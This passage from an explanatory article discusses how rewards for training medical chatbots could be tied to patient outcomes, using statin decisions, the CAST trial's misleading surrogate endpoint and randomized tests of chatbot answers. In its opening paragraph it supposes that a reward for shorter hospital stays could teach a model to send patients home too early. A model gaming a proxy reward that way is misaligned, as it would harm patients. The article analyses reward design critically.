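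Someone also has to decide what counts as a good outcome. Deaths matter most but are rare. Rewarding shorter hospital stays could teach a model to send people home too early. Several outcomes can be combined only by weighting them, and one set of weights won't suit everybody. As the statin table shows, two people with the same risk should make different choices because one of them strongly dislikes taking pills. A reward would need to include each patient's own values, which records seldom contain and which may change after ten years of taking the pills.

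### What developers could do now

Developers could randomly give consenting users one of two answers that physicians consider equally sound, such as two ways of explaining a 4% risk. Within weeks, they could check whether people understood the risk, had their cholesterol measured and made a choice that fitted their stated priorities. Zhao describes similar experiments in which health apps randomize reminders or suggestions many times for each user. Most of these experiments measure short-term behaviour rather than whether users become healthier.

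Developers could also use the Oxford trial's design to produce a reward. They could show different answers to ordinary people and score each answer by how often its readers choose the right level of care. This would cost more than asking a physician for a rating, but it would penalize answers that are correct but confusing. It needs no real patients, but physicians decide the right choice for each invented case, so the reward would still depend on what they believe.

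Physical measurements are appealing because they are available within weeks, but a developer should use one only where trials have tied changes in it to how patients fare on that kind of treatment. Cholesterol is a reasonable choice for statins, since many trials have linked lowering it with statins to fewer heart attacks. The extra heartbeats in CAST were just as easy to measure, but rewarding their suppression would have rewarded a treatment that increased deaths.

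For most questions, the practical approach is to train models with rewards tied to trials and guidelines, which draws on outcomes researchers have already collected, and to test the finished systems in trials like Penda's. Such a trial can show whether a tool helps, even if the trial produces far too little data to train a model.

It would be unethical to train a medical chatbot through the kind of trial and error that makes reinforcement learning work so well in areas such as chess, where a model can lose a million games as it learns. Nobody may let a chatbot tell people with chest pain to wait so that it can learn from the deaths, or withhold statins from heart attack survivors to see how many have another. Companies routinely test different versions of a chatbot on users to see which one they like. Testing which version makes people ill would require consent, independent oversight and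 a rule for stopping early, as CAST had.

Weisenthal considers ethics the main barrier, ahead of logistics. Given the sample sizes, logistics would probably be nearly as serious, even if every patient agreed to take part. Physicians' confidence in a treatment can also be a barrier, because researchers may randomize patients only when there is real doubt about which treatment is better. A cardiologist in 1988 who was sure that flecainide saved lives would have thought the placebo group was the one in danger.
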